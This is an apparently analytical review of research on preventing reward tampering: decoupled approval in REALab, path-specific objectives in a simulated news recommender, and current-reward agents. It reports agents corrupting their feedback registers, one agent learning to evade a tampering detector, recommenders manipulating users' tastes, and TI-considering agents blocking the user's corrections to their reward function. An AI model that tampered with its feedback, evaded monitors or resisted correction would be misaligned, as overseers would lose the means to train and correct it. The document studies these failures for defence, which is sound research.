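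The decoupled agent succeeded in all 1,000 problems and the non-decoupled agent in 35% of them. With no failures in 1,000 draws, the decoupled agent's failure rate on problems of this kind is very probably below 0.3%, which is good evidence against collapse. The result is much weaker evidence about the alignment tax, because an agent that lost 19% of the approver's return in every problem would also have succeeded in all of them. Publishing the average ratio of the agent's return to the approver's would have given an estimate of the tax across 1,000 problems, far more than any other experiment on decoupled approval covers.

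The 80% bar is also measured against the approver's return. This is a fair baseline for the performance loss because the approver is in effect the secure-feedback agent. But the approver may fall short of the best possible return, so 80% of its return could be less than 80% of the maximum.

### REALab and the Unlock Door task

The apple-collecting room is part of REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. They call the two blocks that encode the feedback a *register*. The agent corrupts the next reading if it pushes the offset block, and all later readings in the episode if it pushes the base block. The agent also submits its query through a register.

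In the main task, *Unlock Door*, the agent moves around a large room in first-person view and collects apples within a time limit. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

The secure-feedback agent used R2D2, a Q-learning method for neural networks with memory. The decoupled Q-learning agent used the same method with the discount set to zero, and the policy-gradient agent used PPO. The approver's score for a query was the secure-feedback agent's Q-value for the action, minus that agent's average Q-value over all available actions. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point.

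| Agent | Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return | Gap to the secure-feedback agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-feedback | Q-learning | 6% | 14.8 | |
| Standard | Q-learning | 78% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Non-decoupled approval | Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 | 36% |
| Decoupled approval, no correction | Q-learning | 19% | 10.2 | 31% |
| Decoupled approval | Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 | 20% |
| Non-decoupled approval | Policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 | 9% |
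| Decoupled approval | Policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 | 7% |

The decoupled policy-gradient agent fell short by 1.1 points per episode, and the decoupled Q-learning agent by 2.9. The policy-gradient agent could have left one small apple behind in each episode or missed the large apple in about one episode in nine, and the averages don't distinguish between the two.

The secure-feedback agent had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them. The decoupled policy-gradient agent's rate was the same, as one would expect if it tampered only by accident. The Q-learning agent's rate was higher, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction may work less well with a neural network than with a table. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the paper in his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the higher rate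 could be noise.

With only two training runs per agent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between two agents extends about three times the difference between one agent's runs in each direction. Except for the agents trained on ordinary reward, tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the margin is at most about 9 points either side. The Q-learning agent's excess of 6 points is within that margin and could be due to chance, but the policy-gradient agent's improvement from 18% to 6% exceeds it.

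The same calculation leaves more uncertainty about the returns, which differed between runs by less than 1 point. In the worst case, the interval is 3 points either side. The 7% gap could then be anything from a gain of 13% to a loss of 28%, and the 20% gap could be zero. If the runs differed by only 0.3 points, which the published description also allows, the 7% gap would lie between about 1% and 14%. The paper doesn't give results for individual runs. *Steering RL Training*, a later benchmark of measures against reward hacking in language models, found that multiple seeds were critical for judging how well any of the measures worked.

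### How much of the recovery comes from decoupling

Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from switching from reward to approval with a zero discount. For the Q-learning agents, this switch raised the return from 1.0 to 9.5. Decoupling added another 2.4 points, of which 1.7 came from the importance-sampling correction. For the policy-gradient agents, decoupling added only 0.3.

The non-decoupled agents did well because a myopic agent has no incentive to seek out a register. They mostly gathered apples, and tampered when their route happened to pass close to the blocks. In one published video, the agent collects apples until it meets a register, throws it to produce a high reading, and then goes back to the apples. Tampering this quick is hard to detect from true return because it takes little time away from gathering apples. That may be why the policy-gradient agent could tamper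 three times as often as its decoupled counterpart and still earn almost the same return.

Switching to approval changed the agent's information as well as its time horizon. A standard agent has to discover that standing on a sensor eventually leads to a large apple, whereas an approval agent is told at every step which action a successful agent would have preferred. Some of the increase from 1.0 to 9.5 may be due to this better information.

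Whether myopia is enough depends on the task. If every register lay far from the routes to the apples, a myopic agent would rarely encounter one. It would be less safe with larger actions, because an action such as "tidy the office" can include a sequence of smaller movements, one of which might disturb the feedback. Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to involve actions on that scale, since people can judge them more easily than individual motor commands, and they consider the risk a further reason for decoupling. *MONA* (2025), a later method, doesn't use decoupling. It combines the immediate reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and relies on myopic training to discourage plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

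### The Seek-Avoid task

In a second REALab task, *Seek-Avoid*, the agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids those with negative ones. The experimenters trained the approver for this task with a penalty whenever the true and observed rewards differed, whereas the approver in Unlock Door took no account of tampering.

| Agent | Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return | Gap to the secure-feedback agent |
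|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-feedback | Q-learning | 1% | 14.1 | |
| Standard | Q-learning | 68% | 1.6 | 89% |
| Non-decoupled approval | Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 | 29% |
| Decoupled approval, no correction | Q-learning | 1% | 11.6 | 18% |
| Decoupled approval | Q-learning | 3% | 13.4 | 5% |
| Non-decoupled approval | Policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 | −2% |
| Decoupled approval | Policy gradient | 1% | 13.7 | 3% |

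The gaps for decoupled approval are smaller than in Unlock Door, at 3% and 5%. Among the policy-gradient agents, the non-decoupled one scored highest, with 14.4 against 13.7 for the decoupled one. Neither tampered to any extent, so decoupling had little to prevent. The difference of 0.7 could be a small loss caused by decoupling, or it could equally be chance variation between two runs.

The Q-learning results are harder to explain. Decoupling raised the return by 3.4 points, but a reduction in measured tampering cannot be the reason, because the decoupled agent tampered in 3% of episodes and the non-decoupled agent in only 1%. Disturbances too small to count as tampering may still have misled the non-decoupled agent. Approval for the best movement probably differs from approval for the next best by much less than 10 points, so a corruption well under the threshold could change which movement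 looks better. The higher return may also be due to chance, because non-decoupled Q-learning on Seek-Avoid was the only case where returns varied by more than a point between runs.

The change of approver matters more than the ranking of the agents. When Seek-Avoid used an approver that ignored tampering, as Unlock Door did, the approver's own policy often tampered, and so did agents trained on its approval. The paper gives no returns for these agents. Such an approver doesn't value corrupted readings, so the most likely cause is that good routes through the task run into the blocks. Removing the incentive to tamper does not help in that case, because the agent disturbs its feedback while doing what the approver favors. The low tampering rates in the table came from an approver that could compare true with observed reward, and nobody has direct access to the true reward outside a simulator.

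The penalty may also have lowered the baseline score. The secure-feedback agent in this table is presumably the one that supplied the approval, so it too learned under the penalty. If avoiding the blocks reduced its reward, an agent trained without the penalty would have scored above 14.1 and the gaps would be larger.

### Comparison with a tampering detector

Penalising detected tampering failed in Unlock Door, although it is a more obvious remedy than decoupling. The agent trained against a detector learned to evade it and scored hardly more than the standard agent, while all the approval agents scored several times as much. The models in *Steering RL Training* also sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the monitors meant to catch them.

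A detector has to recognise every form of tampering that the agent might discover, because the agent can exploit any gap in its coverage. An approver has an easier task. Shah gives the example of a personal assistant that trains on a file of its user's satisfaction ratings and could rewrite that file. To judge this action, the overseer only has to see that rewriting the file does nothing to make the assistant useful, and does not have to foresee how it would affect the training.

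The comparison is uneven because the detector's agent had to learn the task from the reward readings, while the approval agents received step-by-step advice derived from a finished solution. Some of the difference in their returns reflects that advice. Developers can also combine the two remedies, penalizing the tampering that the detector catches and using decoupling to ensure that the agent gains nothing from the rest. Or they can use a detector after training to decide whether to deploy an agent, which gives the agent no opportunity to learn the detector's weaknesses.

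### What the 7% and 20% measure

In the notation of the four training conditions, the experiment gives $V_{U,s} = 14.8$, with $V_{R,c} = 13.7$ for the policy-gradient agent and $11.9$ for the Q-learning agent. Without $V_{R,s}$, the loss due to the restriction alone is unknown, but the results do suggest an upper bound. If corruption never improves an agent's true return, then $V_{R,s}$ is at least as high as $V_{R,c}$, and the restriction alone lowers the return by at most $V_{U,s} - V_{R,c}$. On the measured averages, that is 1.1 and 2.9 points respectively, though with only two runs both figures have wide margins of error.

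The policy-gradient agent's total gap of 7% reflects a difference in algorithms as well as the restriction, because the secure-feedback agent learned with R2D2 and the decoupled agent with PPO. The restriction lowers performance by more than 7% if PPO suits the task better than R2D2, and by less if it suits the task worse. The Q-learning comparison is cleaner because both agents use the same method, and it shows a larger gap.

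The source of the approval limits both comparisons. The approver's scores are the secure-feedback agent's own Q-values, so the action with the highest approval is always the one that agent rates highest. A decoupled agent that learned perfectly from these scores would behave just like the secure-feedback agent, and the gap between them would be zero by construction. The measured gap is therefore only the return lost in copying an existing solution from a noisy signal. Agents that imitated a demonstrator's actions, with secure feedback, scored 14.0, close to the decoupled policy-gradient agent's 13.7.

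The copying can go wrong even where the approval is accurate. The secure-feedback agent's Q-values rate each action as if the best possible actions will follow, which can mislead an agent that still makes mistakes. The approver may recommend one more small apple because an expert would still have time to reach the door, while a less skilled agent would run out of time and lose 10 points. Scores based on the agent's own abilities would avoid this, but the approver would have to revise them throughout training. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and leave its effect for future work.

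The imitation results also show that decoupled approval benefits from comparing scores. When the imitators received the demonstrator's actions through a register, their returns fell to about half with one method and a quarter with the other. Random movements often displaced the blocks for the rest of an episode. This shifts all of an approval agent's scores by a similar amount, so their order stays the same. The imitation agents, however, read the number as the label of an action, so a shift gives them the wrong action.

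The setting gives further reasons for caution. Uesato and colleagues say that REALab's corruptions do not satisfy the assumption behind their proofs. The low tampering rates are therefore stronger evidence of robustness, but the proofs do not guarantee them. Shah points out that REALab undoes any tampering by resetting the room after each episode, whereas the effects might persist if an agent rewrote its reward function in the real world. Decoupled approval prevents training from reinforcing an accidental act of tampering, but that doesn't help if the first act is irreversible. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues also described REALab as an internal platform when they announced the work on the forum LessWrong, so an outside group might have to rebuild the environment to check the returns.

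The missing condition would have been among the easier ones to run, since it needs the same agents, approver and room, with approval delivered directly instead of through the blocks. If the decoupled Q-learning agent scored 14 in that condition, then corrupted feedback caused most of its 20% gap. A score near 12 would point to the restriction itself or the difficulty of learning from approval. The existing Q-learning results suggest corrupted feedback, since the gap was only 5% in Seek-Avoid, where the agent rarely tampered, but the tasks and approvers differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive.

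## Path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender system

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated news recommender whose users grow fonder of whatever it shows them. Across 100 training runs for each method, the path-specific recommenders changed users' tastes less than an ordinary one, with comparable accuracy. But the experiment applied the objective to only one part of the training, where accuracy had little room to fall.

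### Computing the score

With a simulator, a designer can compute the path-specific score of a candidate action $a$ in four steps:

1. Choose a default action $\bar{a}$ and a policy $\pi$ for all later steps.
2. Run the simulator forward from the current state with $\bar{a}$, and record the delicate state at each step.
3. Go back to the starting point and run it with $a$, using the same random numbers, but overwrite the delicate state at every step with the recorded value.
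4. Add up the rewards from the run with $a$.

The robust state responds to $a$ as usual. If a good article brings a user back the next day, the recommender still gets credit for the clicks that follow, but only at the rate the default tastes would produce. Strictly, the objective also subtracts the return under the default action, but that return is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change their order.

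Overwriting the delicate state has the same effect as deleting every arrow into it from the agent's action or the robust state. By the path criterion, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state.

Myopic training also removes this incentive, but it removes others that a designer may want to keep. *MONA* applies the path criterion to its own myopic method and proves that the agent has no control incentive on any later state, robust or delicate. A path-specific recommender still gets credit for building a loyal audience, while one trained with *MONA*'s method gets credit only if its overseer's approval accounts for that.

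### Three choices for the substituted value

The designer still has to decide how the delicate state would have changed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set this default value $n$ steps after the current time $t$.

| Choice | Substituted value | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | A draw from $p_{\bar{\pi}}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$, the distribution that a trusted policy $\bar{\pi}$ would produce | A trustworthy policy and a simulator of the whole system |
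| Rule for natural drift | A draw from $\hat{p}(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$, a rule the designer writes | Knowledge of how the delicate state changes on its own |
| Frozen state | $z_t$, the current value | A record of the current value, and reason to expect little change |

Farquhar and colleagues regard the baseline policy as the most principled choice and the other two as heuristics. It is also the most demanding, because the simulator has to show how users would have changed under a policy that nobody ran. A rule for natural drift needs no such simulation, but any error in the rule directly distorts the score. Freezing the state is the easiest option, but its accuracy declines the most over time. A music service that froze a fourteen-year-old's tastes would, three years later, be scoring its recommendations against tastes the listener no longer had.

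Whichever choice the designer makes, the substituted value must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

All three choices also require a causal diagram, at least partial observation of the delicate state, and a decision about which parts of the environment are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues list each requirement as an obstacle outside the laboratory. A recommender's designers can't observe a user's beliefs directly, and deciding which of them a system may try to influence is an ethical question.

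### Why experiments on real users fall short

A simulator can run the same user through the same week twice, which a real service can't do. Without that ability, experiments on real users generally can't determine path-specific effects beyond a single time step. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) proved this with pairs of models that agree on the outcome of every possible experiment but disagree on the path-specific effect.

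The construction translates easily into a recommender. On Monday, the service shows each user either article A (the default) or article B. Some users come back on Tuesday, and all of them acquire a taste for gardening videos. This taste is the delicate state. On Wednesday, a user clicks on a gardening video if they have the taste and are still using the service. Only the users who came back on Tuesday are still using it.

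The path-specific score for article B combines two versions of the week. Whether the user is still there on Wednesday comes from the version in which they saw B, and their taste comes from the version in which they saw A. Only users who would have come back whichever article they saw produce a click. The table describes two populations with different shares of these users.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
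|---|---|---|
| Would come back after A only | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Would come back after B only | 1/3 | 0 |
| Would come back after either | 0 | 1/3 |
| Would come back after neither | 0 | 1/3 |
| Return rate among users shown A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Return rate among users shown B | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Path-specific score of B | 0 | 1/3 |

An experimenter who shows A to half of the users and B to the rest will find the same return rates in both populations. Testing more users would not distinguish the populations, because nobody sees both articles on the same Monday. The data can only show that B's score is between 0 and 1/3. The score would be 2/9 if a user's response to A were unrelated to their response to B, but keen users probably come back after either article, which would make the responses related.

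Avin and colleagues call a variable like the return on Tuesday a *recanting witness*. The action affects this variable, which then affects the reward through one path that counts and another that doesn't, so the variable must take two values at once in the calculation. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics. If a researcher wants the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use held at what it would have been without AZT, pneumonia is the recanting witness, and no trial can measure that effect.

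If no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables, experiments can identify a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues state this condition with a stray "no" that reverses it. Over one time step, nothing lies between the action and the point where the paths divide, so there is no recanting witness. Over several steps, the robust state is almost always a recanting witness, because it affects both later rewards and later values of the delicate state. The effect can still be identified in linear models, and milder assumptions may let a designer bound it, as in the gardening example.

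### The simulator

For their main test, Farquhar and colleagues borrowed an environment from Krueger and colleagues, who call it an extremely crude representation of reality. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type $x$ has a *loyalty* $g_x$, which determines how often users of that type visit, and an *interest* $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. At every step, the simulator does the following:

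1. It draws a user type, favouring those with high loyalty.
2. The recommender sees the user's type and chooses the article type $\hat{y}$ to put at the top.
3. The user clicks on an article, drawn according to their interests.
4. The user type's loyalty rises in proportion to its interest in the top article: $g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat{y}}$, with $\alpha_1 = 0.03$.
5. Its interest in the top article also rises, $W_{x,\hat{y}} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat{y}} + \alpha_2$ with $\alpha_2 = 0.003$, and the simulator then rescales that type's interests so that their squares add up to 1.

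The rise in interest represents the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Because of the rescaling, raising interest in one topic lowers interest in the other nine. A user type with equal interest in all ten topics starts at 0.32 for each. Showing it the same topic about 185 times raises its interest in that topic to 0.71.

The recommender is a small neural network trained by gradient descent to predict which article the user will click. Each step reduces the error on clicks that have already happened, so it doesn't train the network to make future users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so *hidden*, since it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it.

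*Population-based training* can reveal it. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the same starting users. Every ten steps, the algorithm replaced the least accurate fifth of the recommenders with copies of the most accurate fifth. A recommender can do well by having made its users easier to predict over the preceding steps, even if it has not become better at predicting.

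Krueger and colleagues probably ran slightly different equations from the ones they published. The published equations turn interests into click probabilities with a softmax function, which, after the rescaling, can't give any of ten articles more than about a 24% chance of a click, but the paper reports accuracies above 60%. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by using the interest itself as the click probability. They also make ten recommendations per step instead of one.

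### What selection did to the users

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Selection made the recommenders learn faster and predict more accurately. It also made users' interests change sooner and further, and made the mix of user types change faster.

Part of that change would have happened anyway, because a recommender that predicts well keeps showing users their favourite topics, and in this simulator users become more interested in a topic each time they see it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with selection had shifted their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive. The pattern held across settings as long as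 user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves every recommender to a different copy of the users at each step. If a recommender works to make its users predictable, the next recommender to serve them gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over its rivals at selection.

Context swapping worked in two simple tests that Krueger and colleagues designed. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the next move's reward by a full point, so a myopic agent should defect. Populations trained with selection often learned to cooperate instead, which meant they were responding to rewards beyond the current step. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although cooperation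 remained as high as 20% with ten agents and selection at every step.

Some myopic Q-learning agents failed this test without any selection, settling on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs from starting conditions chosen to make this possible. An agent that is cooperating has usually just cooperated, so its estimate of the value of cooperating comes mostly from the state with higher rewards. A discount of zero therefore did not guarantee myopic behaviour here either. The same confounding makes decoupled Q-learning tamper when it lacks the importance-sampling correction.

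In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in users' tastes. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies diverge during training, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in the next. Farquhar and colleagues add that each recommender eventually returns to copies it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. In their runs, swapping slowed learning at first and so reduced the shift. Later it acted as a regulariser, improving accuracy, and users' tastes ended up shifting more.

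### A case where two recommenders change places

Path-specific selection still copies recommenders but uses a different score to choose which ones. For example, a user might at first click on 50% of cookery articles, 50% of football articles and 45% of celebrity gossip. In this simplified example, each showing raises the click rate for that topic by 3 percentage points, with no loyalty or rescaling. A varied recommender alternates between cookery and football for ten showings, while a gossip recommender shows only gossip.

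The varied recommender shows each of its two topics five times, at click rates of 50, 53, 56, 59 and 62%, for a total of 5.6 expected clicks. The gossip recommender's click rate starts lower, at 45%, but rises to 72% because all ten showings build up the same taste. Its total is 5.85 expected clicks, so ordinary selection would favor it.

Scoring the same choices at the user's starting click rates reverses the order, because the gossip recommender's lead came entirely from a taste it had created in the user. The varied recommender gets an expected 5 clicks and the gossip recommender 4.5, so path-specific selection would choose the varied one.

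The other two ways of setting the tastes give the same ranking. A baseline policy that picks among ten topics at random would raise all the click rates equally on average, by about 1.4 points over the ten showings, bringing the totals to about 5.1 and 4.6. A rule that slightly strengthens the user's favourite topic also ranks gossip lower. Since none of these methods changes the order of the user's preferences, they should usually select similar recommenders.

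### Results over 100 seeds

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as the delicate state and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may try to win loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change users' interests. They trained each method for 2,000 steps on each of 100 seeds, with selection every ten steps.

The experiments covered all three ways of setting the tastes. The frozen version scored recommenders against users' interests at the start of training, the baseline policy recommended at random, and the drift rule made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step. Preference shift was the cosine distance between a user's starting and current interests, which is 0 if the proportions between interests haven't changed. By this measure, the user type whose interest in one topic rose from 0.32 to 0.71 would have shifted by about 0.11.

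| Measure | Path-specific selection compared with ordinary selection |
|---|---|
| Preference shift at the end of training | Smaller for all three versions, with the baseline policy marginally best |
| Accuracy | Comparable, with no "meaningful harm" |
| Change in loyalty | About the same |
| Training time | Longer by less than 15% |

Accuracy is the closest thing here to a measure of the alignment tax, but the published result is a set of curves with no stated difference or confidence interval. By Lehr's rule, 100 runs per method are enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more. The decoupled-approval results, with two runs per agent, are far less sensitive. An estimate of the tax with a narrow interval would be more useful than the word "comparable", and the recommender data could probably support one.

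The extra training time is low partly because a simulator holds every user's interests in memory, so substituting other values takes only a little arithmetic. A real service would first have to build a model of its users' preferences and how they change, which could take far more than 15% of training time.

### How much accuracy was at stake

Each recommender in this experiment improves in two ways. Gradient descent adjusts it after every batch of clicks, and selection occasionally replaces it with a copy of a better one. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for selection. The gradient still came from the clicks of simulated users with their current tastes, as it did for the ordinary recommender.

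The fix belongs in the selection score, since gradient descent on past clicks doesn't respond to the incentive to change users' tastes. Gradient descent also kept every recommender in this experiment up to date, whatever the selection score was. Without it, freezing users' tastes in the objective would probably reduce accuracy once those tastes had moved, because a recommender trained to satisfy the starting tastes will make outdated suggestions. An agent trained only on the path-specific return, as in the barging gridworld, would not have this protection.

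Changes in the user base may have made the task even easier. In the original simulation, nearly all visits came from a single user type after a few hundred steps. If that also happened here, the recommenders spent most of their 2,000 steps predicting one kind of user, which almost any method might do well. It would also mean that the recommenders still had a questionable incentive to raise their accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, which Krueger and colleagues warn about. Treating loyalty as robust leaves that incentive in place, so the unchanged loyalty figures are a success only if one accepts treating loyalty this way.

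The accuracy scores also don't distinguish better prediction from more predictable users. The ordinary recommender shifted tastes further with little or no gain in accuracy, so path-specific selection may have given up little accuracy by limiting those shifts in this simulator. Alternatively, it may have given up more but compensated by choosing recommenders that predicted better. Scoring all the recommenders against the starting tastes as well would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also lacks the secure conditions, in which recommendations can't change anyone's tastes, so it can't isolate how much the restriction reduces performance.

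Krueger and colleagues found that selection significantly improved accuracy and training speed, so a designer who switched it off to limit preference shift would lose those gains. Path-specific selection appears to keep them while weakening the shift, which makes it the better of the two remedies in this environment.

### Drift without an incentive

Users' tastes still changed under path-specific selection. They changed even when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the recommender with one that chose articles at random, because showing a topic makes it more popular. An accurate recommender changes tastes more than a random one because it repeatedly shows the same favourites. Path-specific selection removes only the additional change that comes from favouring recommenders for having changed their users' tastes.

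Suppose a third recommender in the constructed example shows only cookery. At the user's starting tastes, its expected number of clicks is 5, the same as the varied recommender's, so path-specific selection ranks the two equally. But it raises the user's click rate for cookery by 30 points, while the varied recommender raises the rates for cookery and football by 15 points each. The path-specific objective neither rewards nor discourages the larger change.

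Farquhar and colleagues call a system stable if accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart with the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. The users in this simulator are far from stable in this sense. One harmful example is enough to disprove stability, which no finite number of harmless examples can prove. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face persuasion from many directions.

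Even then, the most interesting article for someone with a given world view might also be the one most likely to radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change anyone's politics would still show it to get clicks. The Alignment Forum discussion of *counterfactual control incentives* includes the extreme case in which every available post changes opinions, so the agent can't avoid changing them. If the posts are "particularly stupid and viral", the effect may reinforce itself.

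*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts such side effects as part of the problem, defining incentives for influence broadly enough to include accidental ones. It contrasts this with the narrower aim of keeping an agent unaware, during training, of how it could influence its reward function. Path-specific selection in the recommender meets the narrower standard, but a recommender that earns clicks by repeating favourites could still have an incentive to influence its users under the broader definition.

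How serious this is depends on how real people respond to repetition, which Krueger and colleagues assumed in their simulator. *SimUSER* (2025) found a similar pattern in users simulated by language models, with no explicit equation specifying it. Fifty simulated users browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror, then rated 500 randomly chosen films. They tended to rate action and horror films higher, particularly after browsing more than 20 pages, and very different genres lower. A language model may only be reproducing what people have written about such habits, and the paper calls for validation on other data. Experiments on live platforms would be better evidence, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation windows limit them.

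Removing the incentive for drift does not necessarily reduce it, so a designer who wants less drift needs an objective that depends on how much drift occurs. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* takes this approach. It uses a learned model of how preferences change to estimate unwanted shifts, then subtracts a penalty for them.

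## Current-reward and initial-preference agents

Scoring a recommender against its users' tastes, held fixed, is one case of current-reward optimisation. Everitt and colleagues analysed current-reward optimisation in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* but did not measure returns. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a related method on seven simulated tasks in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, and it performed comparably to an agent trained on the true reward. But in a simulated recommender, a penalty on preference shift lowered engagement by 14% to 30%.

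### Planning with the present reward function

At each time step $k$, a current-reward agent does four things:

1. It reads the current state $s_k$ and the parameters $\Theta_k$ of its current reward function.
2. For each policy $\pi$ that it might follow, it uses a model of the environment to predict the states that would result.
3. It scores those states, up to the last step $m$, with the reward function it has now:

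$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \,\Big|\, s_k, \pi\right].$$

4. It takes the first action of the highest-scoring policy, then starts again with whatever reward function it has at the next step.

The designer can train the environment model on past experience. But the agent also needs *query access* to the reward function, meaning it can look up a state's reward without visiting that state. An ordinary agent observes only the reward for the state it has reached. Where query access is impossible, the designer can train a reward model on observed rewards, but any errors in that model will affect the plan.

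The design protects the reward function but not the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there. Exploiting the bug leaves the reward function intact, so a current-reward agent could still do it. They propose applying the reward function to the agent's overall belief about the world instead of its latest observation. This works only if the reward function can interpret that belief correctly.

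### Foreseeing a change or ignoring it

An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work. In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, for example, the agent might push rocks into a goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. This is called *time-inconsistency*, and an agent can deal with it in two ways.

A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will serve its later reward function. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do at each step under each possible reward function. This gives it a reason to preserve its current function, so that its later actions still serve its current goal. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will pursue its current function to the end. It has no reason to protect or change the function, and it doesn't need to predict future reward functions.

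In the gridworld, the user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially gives more reward for rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes the user's square, and on other squares the agent can change the rewards itself. An optimal standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct the reward function and collects diamonds.

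The TI-ignoring agent does better here because the initial function is wrong. A constructed example shows how much the result depends on that error. Suppose an agent has ten steps, and at each step it can add or remove one rock or diamond in the goal area. The true return is the final number of diamonds there minus the final number of rocks. After four steps, the reward function switches from favouring one object to favouring the other, unless the agent has spent a step preventing the switch.

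| Agent | True return if the function starts wrong and the user corrects it | True return if the function starts right and a fault reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | −9 | 9 |
| TI-ignoring | 2 | −2 |
| Trained on the true reward | 10 | 10 |

The TI-considering agent blocks the change in both cases, so it loses one point when the change is a fault and 19 when it is a correction. The TI-ignoring agent accepts both changes. It still loses 8 points when the change is a correction, because it spends four steps collecting rocks before the correction arrives. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the choice between the agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

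An experimenter may choose between these versions without realising it when picking a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore future changes, while some variants of SARSA tend to consider them. SARSA is a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes.

The incentive results for both versions also assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both versions also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function later becomes. For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction.

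### Measured returns

Everitt and colleagues support these claims with diagrams and worked examples, and name experiments as an important next step. A companion blog post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports a small experiment in a gridworld where the agent can push around the words that define its reward, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks, so an agent can earn more by changing the rule to reward rocks.

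The post's current-reward agent learns one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and maximises whichever one the current rule specifies. It does not plan with a model. The standard agent collected more observed reward, but the current-reward agent was "much better" at collecting diamonds. The post presents the returns only as curves and compares only these two agents. Without a secure-feedback agent, the comparison can't show how much the restriction reduces performance.

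Opryshko and colleagues include that baseline. Their method checks each new *transition*, a record of one state, action, reward and next state, before the agent learns from it. It trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new transition and one without. It then simulates runs of $n$ steps with both copies and scores them with the agent's present reward model and value function. If the reward model predicts a reward of $\hat{r}_t$ at step $t$, and the value function estimates the return from step $n$ onwards at $\hat{q}_n$, the score of a run is

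$$\hat{r}_0 + \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat{r}_{n-1} + \gamma^n \hat{q}_n.$$

The agent keeps the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. The reward model continues to learn from transitions that pass, unlike a fixed reward function.

If these scores are always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the method never rejects a transition that would improve the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. The method rejects a transition only when the copy with it scores lower, and errors of at most $\epsilon$ in each score can hide a true advantage of at most $2\epsilon$. By the same reasoning, accepting a transition lowers the true return by at most $2\epsilon$. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still accumulate.

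The tests covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds per method. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that made each rock appear to be worth 10 points instead of its true value of −1. One robot arm could earn a spurious 50 points by staying in a small region for 15 frames. The ordinary agents exploited these flaws. The agents that checked their transitions reached a final true performance comparable to that of the secure-feedback agent in all seven tasks, and reached it faster in three gridworlds. Policies that stopped learning after pretraining did much worse on the robot tasks, so the transition-checking agents' results there did not come just from refusing to learn.

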